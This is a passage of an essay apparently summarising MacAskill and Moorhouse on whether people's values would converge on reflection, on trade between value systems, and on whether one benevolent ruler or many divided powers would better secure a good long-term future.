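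People's values may also seem similar because people haven't reflected much yet. Further reflection could drive them apart, just as two walkers who leave the same place in directions ten degrees apart are less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres, but 17 kilometres apart after 100 kilometres. Some agreement comes from outside pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

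MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is about whether moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If they don't, people who start from different views and reflect in their own ways have no reason to end up with exactly the same values. Even two people who agreed that only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences count as happiness and which kinds of mind can have them.

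People are more likely to agree after reflection if something other than their shared human nature leads them to the same moral view. The arguments for one view might be much stronger than those for any other, or good experiences might have a quality that convinces anyone who has them that they are good. AIs and aliens might then reach the same view. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this more plausible than the common view that humans would agree with each other but not with AIs or aliens. However, their pessimism about human agreement depends on their claim that only a narrow range of futures is close to the best possible. If many different futures are nearly as good as the best, rough agreement might be enough to reach one of them.

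### Trade between value systems

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade, which can work even if most people never come to care about what is right. Suppose one group gets 99.9 per cent of what it wants from the Earth and 0.1 per cent from distant galaxies, while another gets 1 per cent from the Earth and 99 per cent from the galaxies. The groups start with equal shares of both places and trade until the first owns the Earth and the second owns the galaxies.

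| Starting shares of both places | Earth group: before → after | Galaxy group: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Half each | 50% → 99.9% | 50% → 99% |
| 99% and 1% | 99% → 99.9% | 1% → 99% |

Each group gets nearly everything it wants, even if the galaxy group starts with only 1 per cent. In that case, the Earth group gladly gives up almost all of the accessible universe for the last hundredth of the Earth. A ban on selling shares of space would protect poor people from selling too cheaply, but it could also prevent this trade, and so might stop people with unusual values from getting most of what they want.

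The trade works because the groups want different things. If both wanted the galaxies, the group with 1 per cent might never get much more. People with similar values can therefore have less to offer each other than people with very different values. Two groups who both want to fill the galaxies with worshippers, but of different gods, can hardly compromise, though either could trade with a group that wants only to preserve the Earth's forests. Sometimes one use of resources satisfies two groups. If one values pleasure and the other wisdom, they might create people who have both.

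Distance makes trades hard to enforce. *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes someone on Earth who agrees to create the minds that a trading partner in Andromeda values, in return for copies of themselves being made there. If the partner cheats, the person on Earth keeps their side of the bargain for over two million years before the news arrives. A trusted enforcer in each galaxy could check both sides.

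Threats could ruin even a world full of good trades. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless a group that does care gives up its resources. Suppose people use 99 per cent of all resources well and 1 per cent to carry out threats. If the same resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, the harm exceeds the good (100 against 99). People with good values may also refuse to make threats, and so lose resources to those who do.

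Trade also requires that people with good values own something. Suppose one person in a thousand would use resources in the best way. If ten people picked at random controlled everything, the chance that at least one of them was such a person would be about 1 per cent. With 1,000 people in control, the chance would be 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it would be almost certain. Real rulers aren't a random sample, and ruthless people seem more likely to seize power, so the chance for a small ruling group would probably be lower. Even in a democracy, a majority could ban something that it cares little about and a minority values greatly. Animals and digital minds may have nothing to trade, and would depend on people willing to spend resources on their welfare.

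MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survived, the future would on average be worth less than 1 per cent of what it could be. MacAskill now puts the figure at 5 to 10 per cent, largely because of the arguments about trade and convergence.

### One good ruler or many powers

A benevolent ruler of the whole world wouldn't need treaties and would face no threats from rivals. Suppose such a ruler has a 10 per cent chance of turning out to be a tyrant, and each of ten independent powers has the same chance. With one ruler, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone lives under tyranny. With ten powers of equal size, that chance falls to one in ten billion, but there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one is a tyranny. In both cases, a tenth of the world lives under tyranny on average.

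Dividing power therefore avoids the worst outcome if tyrants can harm only their own subjects. If any one power could destroy everyone, for instance by triggering vacuum decay, dividing power would be far more dangerous than concentrating it, because it would raise the chance of having someone who might do so from 10 to 65 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the powers go bad independently. If they all used AI from the same developer, a single flaw could corrupt all of them.

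One ruler could correct a mistake everywhere at once, whereas a treaty may need everyone's consent to change. If each of ten powers has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a good amendment, the chance that all ten accept is only 35 per cent. But the ruler would first have to notice the mistake. MacAskill points out that a dictator needn't listen to anyone who disagrees, and a world with one system has no others to compare it with. Ten powers can try different policies and copy what works. They can still do this under defence-dominance, but they can't rescue people whose government refuses to learn. Since nobody yet knows which values are best, the ability to learn from each other seems a strong reason to keep power divided, at least for a long time.

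A single ruler with no outside rivals can resist competition better than independent powers, which would need one of Assadi's other two safeguards, coordination or strong defences. Strong defences don't prevent a race for unclaimed places, but a treaty that settled claims to them in advance could remove most of the pressure to compete. A commenter on *Freeing Thucydides* thinks such deals would make selection much weaker than deliberate design, and so considers futures like Hanson's burning of the cosmic commons less likely.

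An enforcer strong enough to uphold that treaty would be a singleton. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts that its treaties, like an outright victory, would end with one system holding all military power, and that they would serve whoever was powerful at signing. If AI systems obeyed national leaders personally, those leaders could agree to divide the world among themselves and take everyone else's property. But unlike with a single ruler, several parties would choose the rules, and they could deny the enforcer authority over most decisions. The case for a treaty over a good ruler is therefore strongest if many people have power when the parties sign it and the enforcer can do little beyond preventing conquest and mass destruction.
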